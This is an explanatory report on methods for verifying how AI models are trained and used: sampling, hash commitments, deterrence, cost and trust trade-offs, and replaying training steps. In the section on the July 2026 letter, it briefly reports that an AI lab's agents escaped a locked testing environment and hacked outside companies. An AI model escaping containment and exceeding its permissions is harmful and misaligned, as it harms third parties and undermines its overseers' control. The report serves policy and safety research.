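# The cost and trustworthiness of methods for verifying AI development

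## What is checked, who checks it, and how sampling works

Verification of AI development means checking that a company or a state trained and used its AI models as it says it did. It resembles arms control, where parties who distrust each other want evidence that an agreement is holding, and many of its techniques come from cryptography. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes in its definition the condition that the check must not compromise the AI system's security or the developer's proprietary information. This makes verification harder, because the verifier can't just ask for a copy of everything. Methods differ in what they cost and in how much the parties must trust chips, software, people or each other. The verification frontier consists of the methods that no alternative beats on both cost and the trust required.

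*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parties the prover and the verifier, terms taken from computer security. The prover is the party whose AI development is being checked, usually the operator of the computers. The verifier wants evidence that the prover's claims are true.

In the mildest case, the prover is a company and the verifier is an outside auditor. The auditor sees what the contract allows, and a company that cheats mostly risks its reputation.

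A verifier has more tools when it is the company's own government. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI training through the chips it runs on, notes that regulators can require companies to keep records and can bring civil and criminal penalties against those they catch breaking the rules.

Verification is harder between two rival states. Each must prove its own compliance and check the other's, and each may have a skilled intelligence service and power over the companies in its territory. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty about American ones. A method that works for one prover and verifier can be useless to another pair. For example, a signed statement from an American chip maker might satisfy a regulator in Washington but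 mean very little to officials in Beijing.

### The July 2026 letter

Demand for such checks grew in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune, 2026).

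*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi, reprints the letter in full. The signatories argue that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may therefore need a way to gain time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the means of slowing down together do not exist. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask for a slowdown now. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed, and both companies endorsed the letter.

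The letter does not use the word "verification", but the collective pacing it asks for requires some way for companies and countries to verify that all the others are complying, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out. The think tank IFP, which counted over 1,300 signatories to the letter, called "pacing" a vague term and found that the arguments for the risks of automated research, and for pacing as the answer to them, are largely qualitative. It still recommended building a fully verifiable data center and forming a government and industry consortium to prototype verification technology.

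### What happens in a training run

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The computers take a batch of examples, run the model on it, measure the error, and work out for each weight which small change would reduce that error. A procedure called the optimizer then adjusts all the weights slightly. Most optimizers also keep running averages of recent adjustments, and these make up the optimizer state. One step looks like this:

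$$(W_{t+1}, O_{t+1}) = U(W_t, O_t, B_t)$$

Here $W$ is the weights, $O$ the optimizer state, $B$ the batch, and $U$ the update rule, including settings such as the random seed. A large run repeats this update thousands or millions of times, on hundreds or thousands of chips, for weeks or months.

Every so often the engineers save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often of the optimizer state, so that a crash does not cost them the whole run. For a verifier a checkpoint is a way in. Given the checkpoint at step 5,000 and the next hundred batches, someone with enough hardware can recompute the state at step 5,100 without redoing the 5,000 steps before it. (The weights alone usually won't do, since the next update also depends on the optimizer state.)

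Inference is the use of a finished model. The weights stay fixed and each answer is mostly independent of the others, so a verifier can check inference in small pieces by picking a single answer and recomputing it. Training is harder to check this way because the smallest useful piece of a training run is a stretch of steps that may have occupied thousands of chips at once. Inference also needs far less communication between chips than training does. The two overlap, however, because much current training has the model generate practice answers and then learn from them.

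### What one might want to check

Shavit lists properties that a verifier could establish by monitoring training: the total computing used, what the training data contained, settings such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and how well the resulting model scores on tests. Rules can combine these. For example, a rule might bar a model trained with more than X operations of reinforcement learning on code from exceeding score Y on benchmark Z. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), Amodo, an engineering firm building a pilot system that rechecks AI computations, gives examples closer to the July letter. A verifier could check that a set of computers is doing only inference and no training, or that the model a company runs for its internal research is the same one that passed certain safety tests.

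Baker and colleagues argue that most of the work is the same for all of these problems. The verifier has to find out which models, data and code the prover actually used, and can then run whatever tests the rule calls for. Confirming that a prover followed a rule doesn't show that the rule does any good. For example, a verifier may be certain that a model took fewer than X operations to train and still know little about whether it is dangerous.

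Unlike the other claims, the negative claim "no large training run took place on this cluster" can't be checked against a record of the event. Shavit proposes having the prover show which runs did take place, then checking that those runs account for the chips' use.

### Declared and undeclared work

That gives two jobs, and Baker and colleagues build their framework on the division. The verifier must check that the work the prover declares is genuine and within the rules, and must also rule out work that the prover has not declared. Each half splits again:

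| What the verifier must establish | How a prover could cheat |
| --- | --- |
| Declared work happened as declared | Hand over a false training record |
| Declared work complies with the rules | Declare honestly and hope that nobody notices the prohibited biological data |
| Known computers did nothing else | Fit a secret job in between the declared ones |
| No hidden computers exist | Train on chips the verifier has never heard of |

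A prover who wants to cheat needs only one of these routes and will take the safest, so the whole system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. If the verifier would spot a false record 99% of the time but a hidden data center only 20% of the time, the system would catch a cheating prover about 20% of the time. (Baker and colleagues add that this ignores a prover who commits several small violations in different places, which could be easier or harder to catch.) The weakest part matters when judging the technical methods, because most of them deal with the first row and some with the third. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", from chip features to whistleblowers, each meant to cover all four rows.

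The framework applies only to large-scale work, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Smaller jobs can go undetected because they fall within the margin of error.

Checking declared jobs can help rule out hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier repeatedly makes the prover account for past work. Enough successful checks would show that the declared jobs filled the cluster's time, leaving no spare capacity for a hidden job. This works only for clusters the verifier knows about.

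### Hashes, commitments and challenges

Suppose a prover has saved eight checkpoints, C1 to C8, and wants to commit to their exact contents without showing them to anyone. It can use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

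The prover hashes each of the eight checkpoints to get h1 to h8. It then joins these in pairs and hashes each pair to get four strings, and repeats this to get two, then one. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last string is its root. The prover sends the verifier only the root.

The root is a commitment. It tells the verifier nothing useful about the checkpoints, but the prover can no longer alter any of them without the mismatch showing. (If the data is guessable, say a single yes-or-no setting, the verifier could hash both possibilities and compare. Mixing in a random string beforehand prevents this.)

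The verifier then challenges the prover to produce a randomly chosen checkpoint, say C5. The prover sends C5 along with three strings: h6, the joint hash of C7 and C8, and the joint hash of C1 to C4. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the one it already has. The other seven checkpoints stay private. With a million checkpoints instead of eight, the prover would need to send about 20 strings, or 640 bytes, plus the checkpoint itself.

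Sampling works only if the prover commits to its work before learning which parts the verifier will check. A prover who knew in advance that the verifier would ask for C5 could do C5 honestly and fake the rest. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for auditing a provider's training work, enforces this order by requiring the provider to post its commitments first. The protocol then hashes them together with a public random value that did not exist until after the posting, such as the hash of a later blockchain block, and the result determines which intervals of the run the provider must open. If a run of 100,000 steps has an interval boundary every 100 steps, it has 1,000 intervals, and an audit fraction of 5% means opening 50 of them. Without the late random value, a dishonest provider could privately try many slightly different commitments until one selected only honest intervals.

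A prover can commit to a false record, and the hashes will still match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that matching hashes show that nobody has altered the recorded data, but only recomputation shows that the computation was correct. So a challenge over training usually ends with the verifier, or a machine it trusts, rerunning the selected part of the training.

Who makes the hash also matters. In *OVIG*, the party under audit makes it. In Shavit's design, firmware on the chip hashes the weights in memory at random moments, so that the prover can't swap in innocent weights just before a scheduled snapshot. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a device on the cluster's connection to the outside hashes the traffic, and the prover must later produce a record that matches whichever hash the verifier picks. The designer must then choose how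 much traffic each hash covers. One hash for a whole month takes almost no storage, but checking it means recomputing all of that month's traffic.

### How many checks are enough

Say the prover has committed to a very large number of items (training intervals, answers, whatever the unit is) and a fraction $f$ of them are bad. The verifier picks one at random, and it is clean with probability $1-f$. The chance that $n$ independent picks are all clean is $(1-f)^n$. The verifier wants to know how large $f$ could be without a clean result becoming implausible, and the usual cutoff for "implausible" is 5%:

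$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

| Clean checks | Share of bad items ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of catching one bad item in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% or more | 0.003% |
| 300 | 1% or more | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% or more | 0.3% |
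| 10,000 | 0.03% or more | 1% |

If 1% or more of the items were bad, 300 random checks would all come back clean at most one time in twenty. This holds for a billion items as well as for a million, which makes sampling attractive for very large computations. A clean result does not mean that the prover is honest with 95% probability.

Sampling is bad at finding a single violation, as the last column shows. If exactly one of $N$ items is bad and the verifier checks $n$ different ones, it finds the bad one with probability $n/N$, so a 95% chance of catching it requires checking 95% of the items. Sampling therefore suits violations that involve many items, such as an unauthorized training run that takes months, but does little against a violation that fits into one batch of data.

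The rule also holds only under certain conditions:

- Everything has to be in the committed set. Work that the prover never committed to has no chance of selection, so three hundred clean checks of declared work say nothing about undeclared work.
- A bad item has to look bad when the verifier opens it. If the test recognizes a bad item only with probability $d$, the bound weakens to about $3/(nd)$. A test that misses half of all violations needs twice as many checks, and for a kind of cheating that it never notices, no number of checks is enough.
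- The prover must not be able to predict the sample or decline awkward requests. A missing answer has to count as a failure. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

Shavit applies the same arithmetic to a fleet of 100,000 chips of the NVIDIA H100 class and a forbidden run of about $10^{25}$ operations spread over a year (counting only the part past the permitted limit). The run would occupy about 314 of the chips, or 0.31%. Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip in the run has about a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from any given month. Each random inspection therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence. For 90% confidence the constant is 2.3 instead of 3, and dividing it by 0.3% gives Shavit's figure of 771 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they leave traces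 on fewer chips. For a run the size of GPT-3, about thirty times smaller, the same fleet would need 24,300 inspections a year.

### When the chance of getting caught is enough

Few of these numbers amount to certainty, and the kind of prover determines whether certainty is needed. Cryptographers traditionally assumed one of two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, while a "malicious" party may do anything. Protocols that withstand malicious parties tend to be inefficient. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a third kind, a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy, and Shavit assumes the same of provers in AI.

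Their definition uses a deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If a party follows a strategy that would successfully cheat with probability $p$, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least $\varepsilon p$. The requirement scales with $p$ because a party that cheats one time in a hundred can't be caught more often than that. The protocol must also never accuse a party that did not cheat. This requirement is awkward for AI training because an honest recomputation may differ slightly from the original.

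Accepting an $\varepsilon$ below 1 saves a lot of work. In one of Aumann and Lindell's protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to inspect them. With a similar precaution for the inputs, three copies give $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and ten give about 0.9.

Put as a simple expected-value condition, cheating does not pay when

$$\varepsilon \times L > G$$

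where $L$ is what the prover loses if caught and $G$ is what it gains by cheating. If the loss is ten times the gain, a detection probability just over 10% is enough. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection does not deter.

This version assumes that the cheater keeps the gain after detection. Aumann and Lindell also define a stronger one, in which a party that gets caught learns nothing, and they observe that bank robbery would be harder to deter if robbers could keep the money. AI training seems to fit the weaker version. Shavit warns that a developer can copy a forbidden model's weights undetectably, so detection after training may not take the gain away. Detecting a training run while it is still in progress is therefore much more valuable than detecting it afterward.

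The balance between $G$ and $L$ differs greatly among the three pairs of parties. A company under audit could lose customers and its reputation, and its government can also fine or prosecute it. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a violation by a state, such as sanctions, export controls, abandoning the agreement in return, or even attacks, but nearly all of them also hurt the state that imposes them. A government that expects a decisive advantage from a secret model may judge $G$ larger than any $L$ its rivals would actually inflict.

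The chance of detection, and so the penalty needed to deter cheating, also depends on how many items the prover falsifies. If a verifier checks 300 of a million items at random, a prover that falsifies 1% of them has a 95% chance of being caught, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain will deter it. If the prover can get what it wants by falsifying ten items, the chance is 0.3%, and the penalty would have to be more than 330 times the gain.

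## How cost and trust are measured

A verification method can take little computing time for one party and a great deal for the other, so any estimate of what a method requires should specify the resource and who supplies it. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows cryptographically that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else about the hidden data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time to check one at milliseconds to seconds, though checking took 12 to 47 seconds in the paper's own tests of one system. Generating a proof for a single step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes on a data-center chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

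### Five kinds of cost

Some costs arise during the training run, because the prover's machines have to hash, save or sign data as they go. Xia and colleagues cite a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, so that trusted hardware can later rerun samples of them. This adds 11–36% to the training. For a model with 14 billion weights, the system also stores 179–304 GB for every 2,048 training examples.

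Checking also takes computing power, so a verifier that reruns part of a training run has to own or rent suitable chips. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper from the vendor of a system for verifiable inference, describes how to avoid most of this cost by accepting every result by default and recomputing only those that somebody disputes. That works if somebody has the data and a reason to dispute a result. Between rival states, the prover would keep the data secret, so outsiders would have little to base a dispute on.

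Equipment and its installation are a third cost, which varies widely. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), Cankaya estimates the cost of network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Tapping a data center's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's cost, and tapping the much busier links inside it would cost about 0.2–1.5%. Replacing the AI chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100-class chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

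Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also proposes a target in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping a retrofit below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For those 4 million chips, those limits would be $12 billion and $1.2 billion. (The note on network taps sets the upper limit at 5%.) These are one researcher's guesses about what the parties would accept, and Cankaya adds that it would be sensible to pay huge costs to avoid a catastrophe. The target covers only equipment, so a method could meet it and still slow the run badly. If a cluster needs 11% more computing for the same training, it needs roughly 11% more chips, which exceeds the 10% limit.

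Deployment time matters if an agreement has to take effect quickly. Cankaya wants a system that the parties can deploy in weeks or months, which rules out anything that depends on a new generation of AI chips. It also rules out some retrofits, such as tapping the copper wiring inside racks, which would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates mechanisms for governing AI at inference on a four-point scale of readiness: already in production, two to three years away, five to ten years away, and speculative.

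The exposure of secrets has no obvious price, but one can count the bits that leak. A sealed machine that answers only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit per check through its answers. Deliberate faults can also act as signals and leak slightly more, so Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter when the verifier's programmable machines handle model weights and customer data.

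### What has to be true

A trust assumption is something that must be honest or unbroken for a method's result to be believable. The main ones are:

| What must hold | Where it matters most | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cryptographic assumption | Commitments and proofs | Somebody finds a way to break the scheme |
| An honest and competent chip vendor | Attestation, a signed statement by a chip about the code it is running | The vendor's signing key leaks, or its government demands it |
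| Physical security | Network taps, sealed checking rooms | Somebody runs a cable around the tap |
| Machines the verifier owns | Re-execution | The prover sabotages them before or during installation |
| People on site | Inspections, interviews, whistleblowing | Staff lie convincingly, or inspectors take bribes |
| The prover's word | Self-reporting | The prover lies |

Most methods depend on more than one of these assumptions. Attestation needs a trustworthy vendor, sound cryptography and usually some physical protection. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that current implementations offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. If a method depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of holding, it has about a 73% chance of being sound.

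Redundancy instead lowers the chance of failure. If three machines do the same check and one honest machine is enough, then with the same 90% figure the method fails only 0.1% of the time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses this approach. The 0.1% figure holds only if the machines fail independently, though. Three copies of a processor with the same hidden flaw are no better than one, so Cankaya wants each machine to have a different supply chain and share little code with the others.

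### Trust in both directions

The verifier fears being deceived, the prover fears leaks, and a method can ease one fear by making the other worse. Giving the verifier a full copy of the weights and data would reassure it but expose the prover to leaks. Accepting the prover's word would avoid that exposure but leave the verifier open to deception.

As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that each government is colluding with all its domestic companies. The prover then can't trust the verifier's machines either, because the verifier may have built them to steal data. For network taps, Cankaya proposes sending the hashes out over an optical fiber with a splitter, so that the prover gets a copy of everything the verifier gets. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own records and can see whether the tap has sent anything else, so neither party has to trust the other's processor.

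A full description of a method lists the trust assumptions of both the verifier and the prover. Both lists are short for a zero-knowledge proof, because the verifier relies on cryptography to rule out false proofs and the prover relies on it to keep the data hidden. If the verifier instead re-executes the computation on its own machines, the verifier's list is also short, but the prover has to trust that those machines will not leak its model.

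### Why trust has no single scale

The United States and China would not agree on a trust score for each method. An American firm may consider NVIDIA's signed statements much safer than letting foreign inspectors into its data center, while a Chinese ministry may think the reverse. Cankaya goes further and distrusts any processor not made by the relying party's own country, even after inspection.

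Some comparisons of trust hold for everyone. A method that needs only a secure hash function requires less trust than one that also needs NVIDIA to be honest, since anyone who accepts both assumptions must accept the first. But whether a method that needs an honest NVIDIA requires less trust than one that needs honest guards depends on who is judging. The ranking is therefore a partial order, meaning that not every pair of methods can be ranked.

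That is enough to make the verification frontier precise. Method A dominates method B if, at equal assurance,

- A costs no more than B on any of the five kinds of cost,
- A needs no trust assumption, from either party, that B does not also need, and
- A is strictly better on at least one of these counts.

Methods are compared on so many criteria that one rarely dominates another. Many methods are therefore on the frontier of undominated methods, and being on it means little. Accepting the prover's word is always on the frontier, because no method costs less. It is an open question whether any method on the frontier is both cheap enough to use and acceptable to two rivals.

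"At equal assurance" matters because methods that look alike may establish very different things. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a stated value on some objective, such as a measure of its error on chosen inputs. For a model with 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues list a proving time of 131 seconds for the operations the proof covers, however long the training took. Proving every step of a million-step fine-tuning run, at four minutes each, would take one chip more than seven years. But the 131-second proof does not show how the model got its weights, so a prover that trained on forbidden data would pass.

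Even a proof of every operation can establish less than it seems to. Xia and colleagues warn that the proof will still verify if a provider chooses weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one.

### A run of a million steps

Suppose a training run has a million equal steps, and the parties will spend 1% of its cost on checking. The prover has committed to its records, and the verifier picks steps at random. If checking a step costs $k$ times as much as performing it, the number of checks $n$ that the budget buys is

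$$n = \frac{0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{k} = \frac{10{,}000}{k}$$

The sampling rule then gives the share of false steps that a clean result rules out, at 95% confidence:

| Method | Cost per checked step | Steps checked | False steps ruled out | What the verifier must trust | What the prover must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-execution | 1× | 10,000 | 0.03% or more | The machines that rerun the steps | That those machines won't leak |
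| Proof | 1,000× | 10 | 26% or more | Cryptography | Cryptography |
| Proof | 500,000× | None | Nothing | Cryptography | Cryptography |
| Prover's word | 0 | None | Nothing | The prover | Nothing |

Even if ten proofs find no cheating, up to about a quarter of the steps could still involve it. If a proof costs 500,000 times as much as a step, a single proof would cost half as much as the whole run, or fifty times the budget.

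These rows hold the budget fixed and let the assurance vary, so they are not yet a fair comparison. To match the assurance of re-execution, the prover would have to supply 10,000 proofs. Since each proof costs 1,000 times as much as a training step, the proofs would cost ten times as much as the training run, against 1% for re-execution. Re-execution is much cheaper, but proofs let the prover keep its model off anyone else's machines.

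The result is very sensitive to $k$. The developers of VeriLoRA, a system that proves fine-tuning steps, report about 1,000, but Xia and colleagues measured between 5,000 and 11,100 on a model with 7 billion weights. At 5,000 the budget buys two proofs. At 11,100 it doesn't buy one. (VeriLoRA also covers only a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed.)

Attestation doesn't fit the table well because it covers all of a chip's work, not just a sample. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) collects figures of 1.05 to 2.13 times normal cost for inference in trusted hardware. If the lowest figure carried over to training, covering all million steps would add 5% to the run's cost. It may well not carry over, since the figures come from two older image-recognition networks, far smaller than a frontier language model.

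Cutting each step into 1,000 pieces and proving only some of them might also allow more checks on the same budget. If proving a piece took a thousandth as much compute as proving a step, the budget at $k = 1{,}000$ would cover 10,000 proofs. A prover that had faked entire steps would then be as easy to catch as under re-execution, but one that had altered a single piece of each step would be harder to catch. The prover would also have to commit to the data between the pieces, which brings back the storage requirements. Proving time also falls less than proportionally as the computation shrinks. When Xia and colleagues shortened the input to a fine-tuning step by a factor of 32, from 2,048 tokens (short chunks of text) to 64, the proving time fell by a factor of less than 7.

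### What makes a method good or bad on both measures

Sampling helps most when the work comes in many small, separate units. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. An additional 100 chips, equal to 0.05% of the fleet, could prove about 11,000 answers a day at a published proving speed for a model with 13 billion weights. If none failed, that would rule out violations in more than 0.028% of the day's requests. Proofs look feasible for inference, though they are hopeless for the million-step run, mostly because each answer is a tiny part of the day's work.

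A method is also better if checking the work is much easier than doing it. Baker and colleagues note that one can verify many cryptocurrency mining results almost immediately by looking at the output. Nobody has such a shortcut for ordinary AI training. Proofs can provide one, but the prover has to do extra computation to produce them.

Simple devices can lower both the cost of verification and the trust it requires. The cheapest kind of fiber splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and both parties can examine it under a microscope for hidden parts. Processors are harder to inspect. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon, without adding circuits or changing its layout, and the change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

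The worst methods for cost and trust together are those that need complex new hardware that both rivals must trust. Fitting all AI chips with better security features could mean replacing millions of them, and the verifier would still have to trust whoever designed and made the replacements. A verifier could avoid that trust by emulating the prover's chips in software on its own machines, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs on the order of 10,000 times as much as running the real chips.

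### Published rankings

Xia and colleagues give a compact comparison of the main technical routes:

| Route | Cost | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | High for the prover, low for the verifier | Cryptography |
| Trusted hardware | Low | The chip vendor and the security of its design |
| Replicated execution, with a referee for disputes | Several parties repeat the work | At least one honest provider among them |
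| Fingerprints of a model's internal activity, and replay from checkpoints | Low | Statistical evidence |

Some rankings of verification methods by delay, cost and trust favor proofs, because anyone can check a proof without trusting the hardware. *EigenAI* uses the same criteria but favors re-execution, with financial penalties for operators whose answers turn out wrong. Its system still uses trusted hardware to keep requests private, so users must still trust the hardware vendor. *OVIG* calls trusted hardware efficient but incomplete, since optimized AI workloads running on it can still be attacked through the chip or its host machine.

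The contrast between cryptographic and statistical guarantees is less sharp than the table suggests. If the prover can prove only a sample of its steps, the assurance for the whole run is statistical too. Xia and colleagues suggest committing to everything and proving random steps later. Cankaya reasons similarly but prefers re-execution in sealed rooms if sampling makes cheating risky enough, with proofs as a fallback for when they require less computation.

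Authors disagree more deeply about chips that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into AI chips could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error, but they expect current versions to be hackable. They outline ways for rivals to vet devices together. Cankaya wants the field to "strongly de-prioritize" processors that two rivals must both trust. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers tried to build such electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. That record seems a good reason not to delay an agreement until a mutually trusted AI chip exists.

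Baker and colleagues also judge methods by their rate of false alarms, which a comparison of cost and trust can easily leave out. Even a cheap method would soon wreck an agreement if it kept accusing honest provers. They rate the three methods that rely on people well on price and speed, but call their effectiveness unclear.

Researchers disagree about how close these methods are to being usable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers fast, crude measures, such as unplugging cables between racks, erasing clusters periodically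 and recomputing a sample of outputs. Its author knew of no prototype that performed well enough for such a scheme.

Part of the disagreement comes from assuming different opponents. Ansari finds that the basic technology for 15 of 20 inference-time mechanisms is already in commercial use, but rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI systems itself.

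## Re-running parts of a training run

The simplest way to check a training record is to repeat some of the work and see whether the results match. This method, called re-execution or replay, needs no special chips or advanced cryptography. But two runs of the same step can give different numbers even when nobody cheats, and whoever repeats the work has to see the model.

### The procedure

Take a run of 100,000 steps in which the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps.

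1. Before training, the prover commits to the starting weights, the training code, the settings, and the data in the order in which the run will use it.
2. During training, it saves its full state every 100 steps.
3. It commits to the saved states.
4. A random challenge then picks some intervals, for example steps 41,200 to 41,300.
5. The prover hands over the states at both ends of that interval and the batches in between, and the verifier checks them against the commitments.
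6. The verifier loads the state at step 41,200, runs the hundred steps, and compares the outcome with the prover's state at step 41,300.

A checkpoint has to contain the weights, the optimizer state and anything else that influences the next step. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, also saves the state of the random number generator and the run's position in both the data and the schedule of settings. A replay that lacks any of these can diverge from the original run even if it starts from the right weights.

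*OVIG* requires neighboring intervals to share a checkpoint, the first checkpoint to match the published starting weights, and the last to match the delivered model. This stops a prover from presenting genuine fragments of training that don't connect.

A successful re-run of an interval shows only that the interval's last state follows from its first. If the prover tampers with the model at step 500 and trains honestly from then on, every later interval passes, so the verifier must re-run the interval that contains step 500 to catch the tampering. Training on harmful data also passes, as long as the prover committed to that data.

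### How the method developed

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a model's developer to prove that it had done the computation behind the model. The developer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier replays part of the log, starting with the largest changes to the weights. The paper defined a fake as a log that passes but took less computing than honest training. It argued that the obvious fakes would either take too much computing or leave visible jumps in the weights. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then showed that a cheater could produce passing logs with less computing than honest training.

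Current designs still replay parts of the training run, but they make the prover commit first and mostly choose the intervals at random. Xia and colleagues tested a mixture of random checks and checks on steps whose reported error or update size looked unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of cheating with the learning rate (the setting that controls how large each adjustment is). When the cheating consisted of skipped updates that did not look unusual, the audit took 38% longer. A prover who knows how the checks are chosen would presumably cheat in a way that does not look unusual.

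In 2023, Shavit took up another problem, in which a developer has done a training run but may report a different one that leaves out the forbidden data or settings. Shavit's "proof of training transcript" therefore requires the original record, or one very close to it, and treats any other record as false, however much computing went into making it. Ideally, the developer would commit to its data and settings before the run starts, but Shavit saw no obvious way to do that for reinforcement learning in which the model produces its training data as it goes. Newer systems get around this by having the developer commit to each batch when the run uses it.

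Replaying segments takes a lot of compute, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that take little enough to run on every segment. Their "proof-of-training-data" relies on a model doing unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just learned from. If the record places a batch just before checkpoint 40, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on that batch. The verifier then replays only the few segments that look suspicious.

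This test is decent evidence that the declared data was used, but poor evidence that no other data was. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the test could not reliably detect added data. *OVIG* reports a targeted attack that passed the test and changed the model's answer on 86% of chosen inputs, the same success rate as with no test. A simple replacement is to record a hash of every batch and use replay to show that each training step used only the recorded batch.

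### Why the same step can give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. The bfloat16 number format, common in AI training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. More precise formats have the same problem in later digits.

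GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split a long sum among many groups of threads. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. *DASH* (2026) explains that in the fast version of the attention code, each group adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition therefore depends on small differences in timing, and two runs on the same chip can give different results.

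A different GPU model, number of GPUs or batch size can also change the order, because the software divides the work differently. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which such changes shifted the accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights by up to nine percentage points and the length of its answers by thousands of tokens.

Because the order of addition can slightly change the results, a mismatch between the original run and the re-run doesn't prove cheating. The verifier can either require both runs to add numbers in the same order or accept small differences.

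### Making runs repeat exactly

With a fixed order, some groups of threads have to wait for others. According to *DASH*, this can cut attention throughput by up to 37.9%, though a better schedule made the affected part of the computation up to 1.28 times faster.

Exact repeatability slows a whole training run less than it slows attention, because attention is only part of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. Exact repeatability added 1.6% to the time per step with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096, and 8.2% with 8,192. They did not test longer sequences, but the trend suggests a larger slowdown.

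In that test, each chip stored a slice of the weights and fetched the rest as needed, and making this communication repeatable added almost no overhead. Large runs usually add tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's multiplications across the chips in one machine. The chips must then add up their partial results at every layer. For messages above 128 MB, the fastest method of adding them was not exactly repeatable, and the two settings that were repeatable reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

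Those percentages apply to one kind of communication, not to the speed of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the better setting could add 6–10% to the time each step takes, but they also argue that much of the delay would overlap with other work and so add little to the total. They measured neither the added time nor the overlap, and the special-purpose code they propose as a remedy hasn't been written yet. Their estimate of 2–10% total overhead for a model with 405 billion weights excludes tensor parallelism.

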